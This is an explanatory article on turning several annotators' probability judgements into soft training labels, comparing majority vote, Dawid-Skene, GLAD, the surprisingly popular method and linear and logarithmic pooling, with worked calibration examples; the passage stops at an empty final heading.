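# Aggregating human probability judgements and training models on the resulting labels

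## From a person's probability judgement to a training label

Aggregating probability judgements means combining several people's estimates of how likely a statement is to be true into a single figure. In machine learning, that figure often becomes a label, the answer a model learns to reproduce. After training on thousands of such labels, the model produces probabilities for new questions. The reliability of those probabilities depends on the question people answered, the rule used to combine their answers, and how training rewarded the model.

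### The steps from question to model

An *item* is a question or example that several people judge, and each of those people is an *annotator*. An annotator may vote by choosing one answer from a list, or may give a *probability judgement*, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a statement is to be true. Some researchers avoid asking for the number. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) cite findings that people tend to misjudge their own certainty when they have to state it as a number, so their annotators labelled images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits.

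The next step merges the replies into a label. A *hard label* records a single answer as certain, such as "yes". A *soft label* is a probability distribution over the answers, such as 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", used as the training target. It can come from the *vote share*, the fraction of annotators who chose each answer, or from the mean of their probability judgements. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the long-standing practice as taking a majority vote on yes/no tasks and a mean on rating scales, on the assumption that each item has one true label.

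The same replies can produce different soft labels depending on how they are merged, and the finished label doesn't show which choices were made. Suppose an annotator in the digit study answers "yes" to 7, "unsure" to 1 and "no" to every other digit. Pavlovic and colleagues tried two rules for turning such answers into probabilities. If "unsure" counts as much as "yes", this person's distribution is 0.5 for 7 and 0.5 for 1. If it counts half as much, the distribution is 0.67 for 7 and 0.33 for 1. The researchers then averaged the distributions of about six annotators per image.

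Finally, a program trains the model. For each item, it compares the model's output with the label, computes a number that measures the mismatch (the *loss*), and adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

### An example from natural language inference

Much of the evidence on merged labels comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of judging whether a second sentence is true, given a first. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Each pair has one of three labels: entailment (the second sentence is definitely true), neutral (it might be true) or contradiction (it is definitely false).

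One pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Of five annotators, three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The hard label is neutral. A soft label from the same votes would be 0.2 for entailment, 0.6 for neutral and 0.2 for contradiction. Bowman and colleagues collected five votes for about a tenth of the corpus and accepted any answer that at least three annotators shared. All five agreed on 58% of those pairs, and no answer received three votes on 2%.

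Votes don't record how likely each annotator thought the second sentence was. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) relabelled part of SNLI with probabilities. Annotators moved a slider to show the probability of the second sentence given the first, and the mean of two or three replies became the label. SNLI lists five continuations of "A man is singing into a microphone" as neutral. Their new labels ranged from 95% for "A man performs a song" to 0.6% for his singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. A model trained on the hard labels receives the same target for all five.

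### Measuring outputs against labels

A classifier computes a raw score for each answer, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

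The remaining measures are easiest to follow on a yes/no item. Suppose the soft label for "yes" is 0.6 and the model outputs 0.9.

*Cross-entropy*, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the label's probability for answer k and qₖ is the model's. Here the label's probability for "yes" is 0.6 and the model's is 0.9, so the loss is −(0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1) = 0.984. If the model's output were 0.6, the loss would be 0.673. With a hard label of "yes", an output of 0.9 has the lower loss, at 0.105 compared with 0.511 for an output of 0.6.

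Treating the votes as separate labels gives the same average loss, since six "yes" votes at a loss of 0.105 and four "no" votes at 2.303 also average 0.984. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove more generally, in *Same Target, Different Basins*, that drawing one annotator's vote at random for each pass through the data gives the same expected loss as training on the vote shares.

*Squared error* is the square of the gap, (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Forecasters call it the *Brier score* when they compare the output with what turned out to be true. An output of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no", and lower is better. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles these figures. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) note in *Classifier Calibration* that both versions are in use.

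*Entropy*, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how spread out a single distribution is. A hard label has entropy 0, a 0.6/0.4 split has 0.673, and an even split has 0.693, the maximum for two answers.

*KL divergence* (named after Kullback and Leibler) is the cross-entropy minus the label's entropy, which here is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311. It is zero only when the model's output matches the label. The model cannot change the label's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains on cross-entropy and reports KL divergence. KL divergence also depends on direction, and is 0.226 in this example when measured from the model's distribution to the label's.

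*Calibration* is a property of many outputs together. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with probability 0.7, 70% are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns probability 0.7 to its answers on ten items. The model is calibrated at that level if seven of the answers are right, but not if only four are. Weather forecasters were checking their forecasts this way a century ago. In a table from 1920 that Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that gave it a probability between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

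Researchers often summarise calibration as *expected calibration error*. They sort outputs into bins, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. For example, if a model gets four of ten answers right at 0.7 confidence and nine of ten right at 0.9, its error is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. A low error does not prove that a model is skilled. Pavlovic points out that if seven of ten pictures show cats, a model that answers "cat" with probability 0.7 every time has an error of zero, even though it does not distinguish one picture from another.

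### Three items with ten annotators each

Three invented yes/no items make the effects of merging easier to see. Ten annotators give a probability judgement on each.

| Item | Replies | Mean | Annotators above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten say 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 of 10 |
| B | five say 0.05, five say 0.95 | 0.5 | 5 of 10 |
| C | six say 0.6, four say 0.05 | 0.38 | 6 of 10 |

Items A and B both have a mean of 0.5, though nobody's judgement of item B is close to that. All the doubt in item A is *within-person uncertainty*, because each annotator is unsure and they agree with one another. Item B mostly shows *between-person disagreement*, with ten fairly confident people in two opposed groups. A model trained on the mean gets the same target for both items.

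In item C, the merging rule determines which answer wins. If each annotator votes for the answer they think more likely, "yes" wins with 0.6 of the votes. The mean probability of "yes" is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.38, which favours "no", because the four doubters are much surer than the six who lean towards "yes".

### What a label of 0.6 can mean

Each annotator may be 60% sure, which is the same situation as in item A with a different number. Only probability judgements or some other report of confidence can reveal this.

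A label of 60% can also mean that 60% of people say yes, each with any degree of confidence. Viewers of The Dress, a well-known photograph, disagree about its colours. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that averaging their judgements would suggest great uncertainty, even though each viewer is adamant. Such disagreement is easy to confuse with individual doubt. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting sarcasm in an African language, takes the mean of three yes/no votes and describes the result as preserving "annotator uncertainty". The intermediate labels, on 16.1% of the texts, show that the annotators disagreed, but yes/no votes don't record how unsure each annotator was.

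A third possibility is that the answer is true in 60% of such cases. Weather forecasts work like this. The UK Met Office, quoted by Silva Filho and colleagues, explains that an 80% chance of rain means that rain should fall where you are on about 80% of the days with such a forecast. It does not mean rain over 80% of the region, or for 80% of the day. Annotators can estimate such a frequency, but checking their estimates requires a record of outcomes.

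Finally, everyone may be certain that the property holds partly, to a degree of 0.6. Ying and colleagues had 117 people rate answers to items from nine AI benchmarks on a slider and state their confidence separately. On average, people rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, although the benchmark's hard label was "unsupportive". Across the benchmarks, people often gave middling ratings with high confidence. A rating of 69 from a confident person means "fairly supportive", not a 69% chance that the remark is supportive.

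Researchers formalise the degree to which a label applies in more than one way. Geng (2014), in *Label Distribution Learning*, treats it as the label's share of a full description. For example, a face might be 0.6 happiness and 0.4 surprise, with both labels correct. Geng distinguishes this share from the probability that a label is correct and from *fuzzy membership*, a truth value between completely false and completely true. Shares have to sum to 1, but *Fuzzy Label* (2025) argues that real labels overlap too much for that constraint.

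### Two standards for a trained model

A model's probability is ambiguous in a similar way. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers judge the same kind of output by two standards. The first is truth, which means that if a model gives 100 answers with probability 0.9, 90 should be correct. The second is the spread of human opinion, which means that on each item, the model's probability for an answer should equal the fraction of people who would choose it.

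The standards can require very different outputs. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that matches opinion outputs 0.6 for that statement, while one meant to predict whether the statement is true outputs something close to 0 if it has learned that the capital is Canberra. Which is better depends on the purpose. Ying and colleagues argue for comparing models with the distribution of human judgements on matters such as humour or moral permissibility, which lack an agreed standard of correctness, but accept that copying human errors may do harm in areas such as theorem proving.

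They also need different data. Testing for truth requires many items with known answers, because a single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Testing against opinion can be done one item at a time, but it requires a good estimate of the *human judgement distribution*, the full spread of annotators' replies on one item. Five votes give only a rough estimate. If 60% of a large population would say yes, the share saying yes among five randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.05 among 100 people.

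In practice, the truth standard often rests on opinion too. When no outside answer exists, researchers commonly treat the majority vote as correct, so a "calibrated" model is one whose confidence matches how often it agrees with the majority. Under either standard, an output of 0.5 for each of two answers is ambiguous, because people may be evenly divided or the model may be unreliable on that item. Baan and colleagues think both kinds of information matter and recommend against relying on a single distribution to represent both.

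## Majority vote and models of annotator reliability

Majority vote counts how many annotators chose each answer and returns the answer with the highest count. If the annotators gave probabilities, those above 0.5 are first converted to "yes" votes and those below 0.5 to "no" votes. The votes don't record how sure each person is, so "yes" wins on item C of the earlier example even though the mean probability is 0.38. Items A and B need an extra rule, because a reply of exactly 0.5 falls on neither side of the threshold and five votes against five is a tie. The dataset's makers might break a tie at random or by asking one more person.

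In *Peerannot*, a software library for crowdsourced labels, Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024) call the vote share the "naive soft" label. This label preserves the split in the votes but gives a careless annotator the same weight as an expert.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter picks the correct one with the same probability p. It also assumes that voters err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above 0.5 and approaches 0 if p is below 0.5.

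If three voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. This probability rises to 0.837 with five voters, 0.922 with eleven, and above 0.9999 with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.352 with three voters and 0.247 with eleven.

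To see why, suppose we add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the majority led by one vote. We can then treat the last person's vote as decisive, with the other votes cancelling out. The newcomers correct a wrong result with probability (1 − p)p², when the last person was wrong and both newcomers are right. They overturn a right result with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above 0.5.

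The argument fails when annotators make the same errors. Suppose 20% of items contain a cue that misleads everyone, and on the rest each annotator is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each annotator is still right on 70% of all items, as before. But the majority is wrong on every misleading item, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many people vote.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a real case of this kind. They asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to guess the market price of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so a low guess is sensible for someone who doesn't recognise the piece. But everyone on the panel knows they are rare, and a vote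 counts that shared knowledge once for each person who relies on it.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

Majority vote also ignores differences in skill between annotators. If we knew the true answers, we could measure each annotator's error rates and weight their votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these rates without knowing the true answers. They applied their method to patient records, where observers make mistakes and the truth may be unavailable.

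In the Dawid-Skene model, each annotator has an error table (often called a confusion matrix). For every true answer, it gives the probability of each reply. One annotator might say "yes" on 90% of the items where "yes" is true, and also on 30% of those where "no" is true. A program estimates the tables and the true answers together, by a procedure called *expectation-maximisation* (EM). Lefort and colleagues describe these steps:

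1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at the true answer to each item.
2. Treating the guesses as true, calculate each annotator's error table and how common each answer is.
3. Using those figures, apply Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, one annotator is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says "yes" and the others say "no". The first reply multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each of the others multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The resulting odds are 8.4 to 1, a probability of 0.89 for "yes", although "no" won the vote. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. If the same misleading detail fooled two of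 them, the calculation counts it twice.

*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which also models how difficult each item is. It replaces the error table with one number per annotator, the skill α, and one positive number per item, the easiness β. The probability that an annotator answers correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). An annotator with skill 2 is right with probability 0.88 on an item with easiness 1, but only 0.55 on one with easiness 0.1. A negative α describes someone who is wrong more often than right on yes/no items. GLAD has far fewer quantities to estimate than Dawid-Skene, which needs a table of 25 entries per annotator when there are five possible answers. But GLAD assumes that an annotator who errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers, so it can't represent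 someone who regularly confuses two particular answers.

How much these models help depends on whether annotators behave as the models assume. Lefort and colleagues simulated 30 annotators and 200 items with five possible answers, collecting ten replies per item. They first generated replies from the Dawid-Skene model, with annotators erring independently. This was close to the best case for Dawid-Skene, which recovered 89% of the true answers, compared with 77.5% for both majority vote and GLAD. In a second simulation, 24 "students" copied the error tables of six "teachers". Dawid-Skene recovered 75.5%, majority vote 71% and GLAD 64.5%. A variant of Dawid-Skene that sorts annotators into groups with a common error table did best, at 81.5%.

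Real datasets can also have too few replies for such estimates. Lefort and colleagues trained image classifiers on LabelMe, a set of photographs with at most three labels each, after merging the labels by different methods. The classifier trained on Dawid-Skene labels was right on 81.1% of test images, compared with 85.6% for majority vote and 87.5% for GLAD.

### When plain voting does as well

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of combining human and machine decisions, notes that simple unweighted voting is surprisingly hard to beat consistently. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) worked out when no method can beat it. They compared it with an ideal aggregator that knows the annotators' true error rates and how common each answer is. They considered yes/no items with an odd number of annotators who share the same error rate r,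 below 0.5. In this case, majority vote matches the ideal aggregator on every item if and only if the fraction of items whose true answer is "yes" lies between r and 1 − r.

Whether majority vote matches the ideal aggregator depends on the closest votes. If annotators have an error rate of r, a one-vote lead for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by (1 − r)/r, which is 7/3 when r is 0.3. If 80% of true answers are "no", the odds of "yes" start at 0.25, and a one-vote lead raises them only to 0.58. The ideal aggregator therefore answers "no" even when two of three annotators say "yes". Purificato and colleagues simulated this case and found that majority vote was right on 78.6% of items, compared with 80.2% for Dawid-Skene and 84.1% for the ideal aggregator. When they made the two answers equally common and cut the error rate to 0.1, every method they tried was right on 97.1% of items.

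If annotators miss "yes" and "no" at different rates, the condition is more complicated and depends on the number of annotators. In one simulation, annotators recognised one class 60% of the time and the other 90% of the time, and 90% of the items belonged to the first class. Majority vote scored 67.8% and the ideal aggregator 91.5%. In practice nobody knows the true rates, so Purificato and colleagues also provide a test that uses estimated ones. Passing the test guarantees with high probability that majority vote is optimal, but datasets where majority vote is optimal often fail it.

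These results mostly concern annotators who are equally reliable. On a real dataset of 4,999 yes/no items with five labels each, majority vote was right on 88.7%. A benchmark that used the annotators' average error rates did only slightly better, at 89.1%, but a method that gave more weight to better annotators reached 90.4%. Dawid-Skene scored 50.2%, about chance. A procedure that starts from the majority vote shouldn't fall that far on such data, so the score probably reflects a problem with the fitting and is weak evidence against the model.

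### Can a vote share be read as a probability?

Under Condorcet's assumptions, the vote share is the wrong probability to use as a soft label. Suppose 100 independent annotators, each right 70% of the time, judge an item, and 70 say "yes". Each "yes" vote multiplies the odds that the answer is "yes" by 7/3, and each "no" vote divides them by the same amount. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the 40 surplus "yes" votes bring the odds to hundreds of trillions to one. "Yes" is then practically certain to be right, although the vote share is only 0.7, which reflects how often one such annotator is right.

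Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, is the first to study whether merged labels are calibrated. They illustrate calibration with 40 multiple-choice questions, each answered by 100 people. On 20 of them, the four options receive 60, 20, 10 and 10 votes. The vote shares are calibrated here if the first option is correct on 12 questions, the second on 4, and the others on 2 each. On the other 20 questions, the votes are 80, 10, 5 and 5, and the first option is correct on 15. It is therefore correct 75% of the time with an 80% vote share, but with only 20 questions the gap could be due to chance.

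Singer and colleagues then tested the common methods on 39 datasets with human annotators, covering images, sentiment, toxic comments and other language tasks. The average expected calibration error was 12.0% for majority vote, 13.6% for Dawid-Skene, 13.7% for GLAD and 12.5% for CrowdFM, a recent neural network pretrained on synthetic data. Majority vote was underconfident, meaning that the winning answer was right more often than its share of the votes suggested, while the other three methods were overconfident.

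A theorem by Singer and colleagues shows why adding votes doesn't remove the underconfidence. It applies to a growing crowd whose vote shares settle at a fixed value for each true answer. If annotators are right 70% of the time, the share of "yes" settles at 0.7 when "yes" is true and at 0.3 when "no" is true. A share of 0.7 then always means "yes", so the correct probability of "yes" is 1, not 0.7. They prove that the calibration error disappears in the limit if and only if the crowd's average accuracy approaches 100%. The result also covers weighted votes, as long as no small group keeps a large part of the weight, and it assumes that annotators err independently given the true answer.

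They also prove that Bayes' rule, applied with the true error rates, gives perfectly calibrated probabilities. Dawid-Skene applies the same rule with estimated rates, and its overconfidence probably comes partly from errors that annotators share. In the earlier example, where 20% of items mislead everyone, ten annotators agree unanimously on every misleading item but on only 26% of the others, so a unanimous answer is right only 51% of the time. Dawid-Skene cannot identify the misleading items. It would treat the unanimous answers as correct, estimate that each annotator is right about 90% of the time, and give those answers a probability very close to 1.

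Singer and colleagues could compare people with language models on one dataset, 800 pairs of texts from RTE, a textual-entailment benchmark that resembles NLI but has only two answers. Each pair had ten human judgements, drawn from a pool of 164 non-experts. On these judgements, majority vote had a calibration error of 16.9% and Dawid-Skene 6.8%. When eleven language models answered the same items, majority vote did better, with an error of about 2% compared with 9% for Dawid-Skene. The researchers don't establish why, but one possible reason is that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it would be among independent voters.

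In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, and one of 55% did little better than chance. A majority could be wrong no matter how many people voted, because the evidence available to the whole crowd sometimes favoured the wrong answer. Whether a share of 0.9 means a probability of 0.9 therefore depends on how often a crowd errs together, which can't be estimated from the votes on a single item.

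A dataset's makers can correct its probabilities if they know the true answers to some items. The standard method is *temperature scaling*, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16 when T is 0.5, and move closer together when T is above 1. The makers choose the T that best fits the known answers. This works poorly for vote shares because a unanimous share of 1 remains 1 at any temperature, and two items with the same split always receive the same corrected value, regardless of who cast the votes.

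Singer and colleagues therefore average the vote share, the Dawid-Skene probability and the output of whichever method they want to correct, so that underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel. They then fit the temperature. The table gives the average calibration errors on the 39 human datasets.

| Method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Mixing, then scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
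| Dawid-Skene | 13.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| GLAD | 13.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| CrowdFM | 12.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |

Mixing helped majority vote, but scaling alone was slightly better for the other three. The gain for majority vote was largest on the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten annotations per item, where its error fell from 12.3% to 1.9%. But on the language models' RTE answers, where the vote shares were already close to calibrated, scaling raised majority vote's error from 2.0% to 11.9%, and mixing and then scaling raised it to 8.5%. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

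### When an informed minority is right

Reliability models need each annotator's answers to many items. They also start from the majority answer, so they can't easily find the correct one when most people share a false belief about a question. Prelec and colleagues propose the *surprisingly popular* method for such cases. Each person answers the question and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that receives a larger share of the votes than people predicted.

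Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a high "yes" vote. The actual "yes" vote is lower than the average prediction, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" gets more votes than predicted and is correct.

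The rule can be justified by comparing two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. Suppose 90% of people would say yes in the first world and 60% in the second. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If the actual yes vote is 60%, it is lower than people predicted, so the correct answer is no. Majority vote can't distinguish the two worlds because most people say yes in both.

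Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. In the survey, "yes" and "no" voters on the Philadelphia question were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence can be insufficient to identify the correct answer even when everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof uses idealised versions of the two questions, which differ in people's background beliefs about how likely "yes" is and how people would vote if each answer were correct.

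| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| "Yes" share that yes voters predict | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| "Yes" share that no voters predict | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and probability judgements, with a mean probability of 0.5 for "yes". Only the predictions differ, so no merging rule that uses only the probabilities could get both answers right.

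Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on trivia. In the art study, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias towards low prices. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out that if people have no idea what others think and their predictions come out at 50/50, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's.

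Results for future events are weaker. Lee, Danileiko and Vi applied the method to a season of American football and first reported that it beat majority vote. After fixing a coding error, they published a corrigendum in which it did slightly worse. In one game, 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns, while participants predicted on average that 20% would, so the method chose the Browns, who lost. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* Among all participants in their football study, the method was right on 51.4% of games, compared with 53.9% for majority vote. It was narrowly ahead among those who scored highest on a football quiz (60.2% to 59.0%), on the 2018 US elections (80.0% to 79.1%), and on basketball games with a knowledgeable crowd (67.3% to 65.9%).

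The surprisingly popular rule may not work well for language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which studies how to combine several models' answers, proves that under its assumptions the rule is less accurate on average than majority vote. In one of its examples, majority vote is right with probability 7/8 and the surprisingly popular rule with probability 3/4.

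## Averaging probabilities

When annotators give probabilities, a dataset's makers can average them instead of converting them to votes. The result depends on which average they choose. On item C of the earlier example, where six annotators say 0.6 and four say 0.05, three common averages give 0.38, 0.28 and 0.6.

### The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median

The *linear pool* is the arithmetic mean. If n annotators give probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for "yes", it is

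(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For item C, this is the mean of 0.38 calculated earlier.

The *logarithmic pool* uses the geometric mean. For each answer k, we multiply the annotators' probabilities and take the nth root:

gₖ = (p₁ₖ × p₂ₖ × … × pₙₖ)^(1/n)

These figures usually sum to less than 1, so we divide each by their total, Z. In item C, g is 0.222 for "yes" and 0.565 for "no", so Z is 0.787 and the pooled probability of "yes" is 0.222 / 0.787 = 0.28. On yes/no items, averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives the same result. For example, replies of 0.6 and 0.05 have log-odds of 0.41 and −2.94. The mean log-odds over all ten annotators is −0.93, which converts back to a probability of 0.28.

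The *median* is the middle reply once the replies are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even. The fifth and sixth replies to item C are both 0.6, so the median is 0.6.

The averages differ in how they treat extreme replies. If one of the four doubters said 0.001 instead of 0.05, the mean would fall only from 0.38 to 0.375, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.28 to 0.21. A single reply of exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0, unless someone else says 1, in which case it is undefined. The median stays at 0.6 however low the doubters go. When there are more than two answers, though, the medians need not sum to 1. If three annotators each give 0.8 to a different answer and 0.1 to the other two, the median is 0.1 for every answer.

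Both pools can give some people more weight than others. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. The linear pool is 0.5 with equal weights, and 0.46 if the third, who doesn't work directly on polio, counts half as much as each of the others. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that equal weights are the best fixed weights under squared error if, on average, all the forecasters do equally well and every pair of them differs by the same amount.

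### What each average minimises

Each of these averages is the single probability closest to the annotators' answers, under a different measure of closeness. The two pools both use KL divergence, but in opposite directions.

Choosing a pooled distribution q to minimise the KL divergence from an annotator's distribution p to q is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, as when training a model on a label. The average cross-entropy over annotators is −Σ p̄ₖ ln qₖ, where p̄ₖ is the mean probability of answer k. This is lowest when q equals p̄, the linear pool.

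In the other direction, the KL divergence from q to one annotator's distribution is Σ qₖ ln qₖ − Σ qₖ ln pₖ. Averaging over annotators replaces ln pₖ with ln gₖ, because the mean of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. This average equals the KL divergence from q to the logarithmic pool, minus ln Z. Z doesn't depend on q, so the average is smallest when q is the logarithmic pool. This direction heavily penalises putting probability on an answer that any annotator considers very unlikely, which is why the four doubters lower the logarithmic pool so much.

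The median minimises the mean absolute difference from the replies. The table gives all three measures for item C, with the lowest value in each column in bold.

| Average | "Yes" | Mean KL, annotator to pool | Mean KL, pool to annotator | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.38 | **0.181** | 0.261 | 0.264 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.28 | 0.203 | **0.239** | 0.284 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.279 | 0.458 | **0.220** |

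Krüger considers it a drawback that the answer depends on the order in which we compare two distributions. Squared distance is the same in either order, and the linear pool minimises it.

### Why averaging reduces squared error

Let t be the true answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let m be the mean of the replies. Each annotator's error splits into two parts:

pᵢ − t = (pᵢ − m) + (m − t)

If we square both sides and average over the annotators, the cross term 2(pᵢ − m)(m − t) disappears, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. This leaves

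(m − t)² = average of (pᵢ − t)² − variance of the pᵢ

The squared error of the mean judgement equals the annotators' average squared error minus the variance of their judgements. On item C the variance is 0.0726, so averaging reduces the squared error by that amount whichever answer is true. The error falls from 0.457 to 0.384 if the true answer is "yes", and from 0.217 to 0.144 if it is "no".

Elkin and Pettigrew call this the Diversity Prediction Theorem, and use it to argue for linear pooling when someone with no expertise must choose between averaging the experts and picking one at random. They also prove that no other estimate has the same guarantee when the true value could be any number. For probabilities, t can only be 0 or 1, but the other averages can still do worse than the average annotator. On item C, the logarithmic pool does so if the answer is "yes", with a squared error of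 0.516, and the median does so if the answer is "no", with a squared error of 0.36.

Under cross-entropy, the logarithmic pool has a fixed advantage over the average annotator. On item C, its loss is lower than the average annotator's by 0.239, which is −ln Z, whichever answer is true. The linear pool's loss is also lower, but by 0.54 if the answer is "yes" and 0.09 if it is "no". Krüger relates both cases to Neyman and Roughgarden's general result that each scoring rule has a matching pool whose gain doesn't depend on the outcome.

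The identity compares the mean with the average annotator, so the best annotator can still have a lower error than the mean. If the answer to item C is "no", the four doubters each have a squared error of 0.0025, far below the mean's 0.144. The identity also holds for any set of numbers, including wild guesses, so it can't show that the answer is "yes" for 70% of items with a mean of 0.7.

### Averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

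Even if every annotator is calibrated, the mean of their probabilities generally isn't. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and two annotators each have a separate clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each says 0.7 if their clue points to "yes" and 0.3 if it points to "no", so both are calibrated. When both say 0.7, the mean is 0.7, but "yes" is true in 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of those cases. When they disagree, the mean is 0.5, which is correct.

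Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have some weight. The squared-error identity shows why. A calibrated forecaster who says p has an average squared error of p(1 − p). If the mean m were calibrated, its average squared error would be m(1 − m), which equals the average of the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus the variance of the replies. But the mean's actual error is the annotators' average error *minus* the variance. Averaged over many items, the mean's error is therefore lower than it would be under calibration, by twice the variance. In the two-clue example, the variance averages 0.0168, and the mean's squared error is 0.1932 instead of the 0.2268 that calibration would imply. Krüger proves the same doubling for a wide family of scoring rules.

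Trusting an average of experts' probabilities can be inconsistent. Elkin and Pettigrew consider someone with no opinion who, after hearing only one of two experts, would adopt that expert's probability. If the experts might disagree, also adopting the mean after hearing both would make this person's beliefs incoherent.

These results assume that the individuals are calibrated. If they are overconfident, the underconfidence of averaging can partly cancel their errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that Hora found this both in theory and in data. For example, suppose the two annotators with clues say 0.9 instead of 0.7, and 0.1 instead of 0.3. Each is now right only 70% of the time at 90% confidence. When they agree, averaging leaves their confidence at 90%, but they are right 84% of the time. When they disagree, the mean is 0.5, which is correct.

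### Extremising and shared evidence

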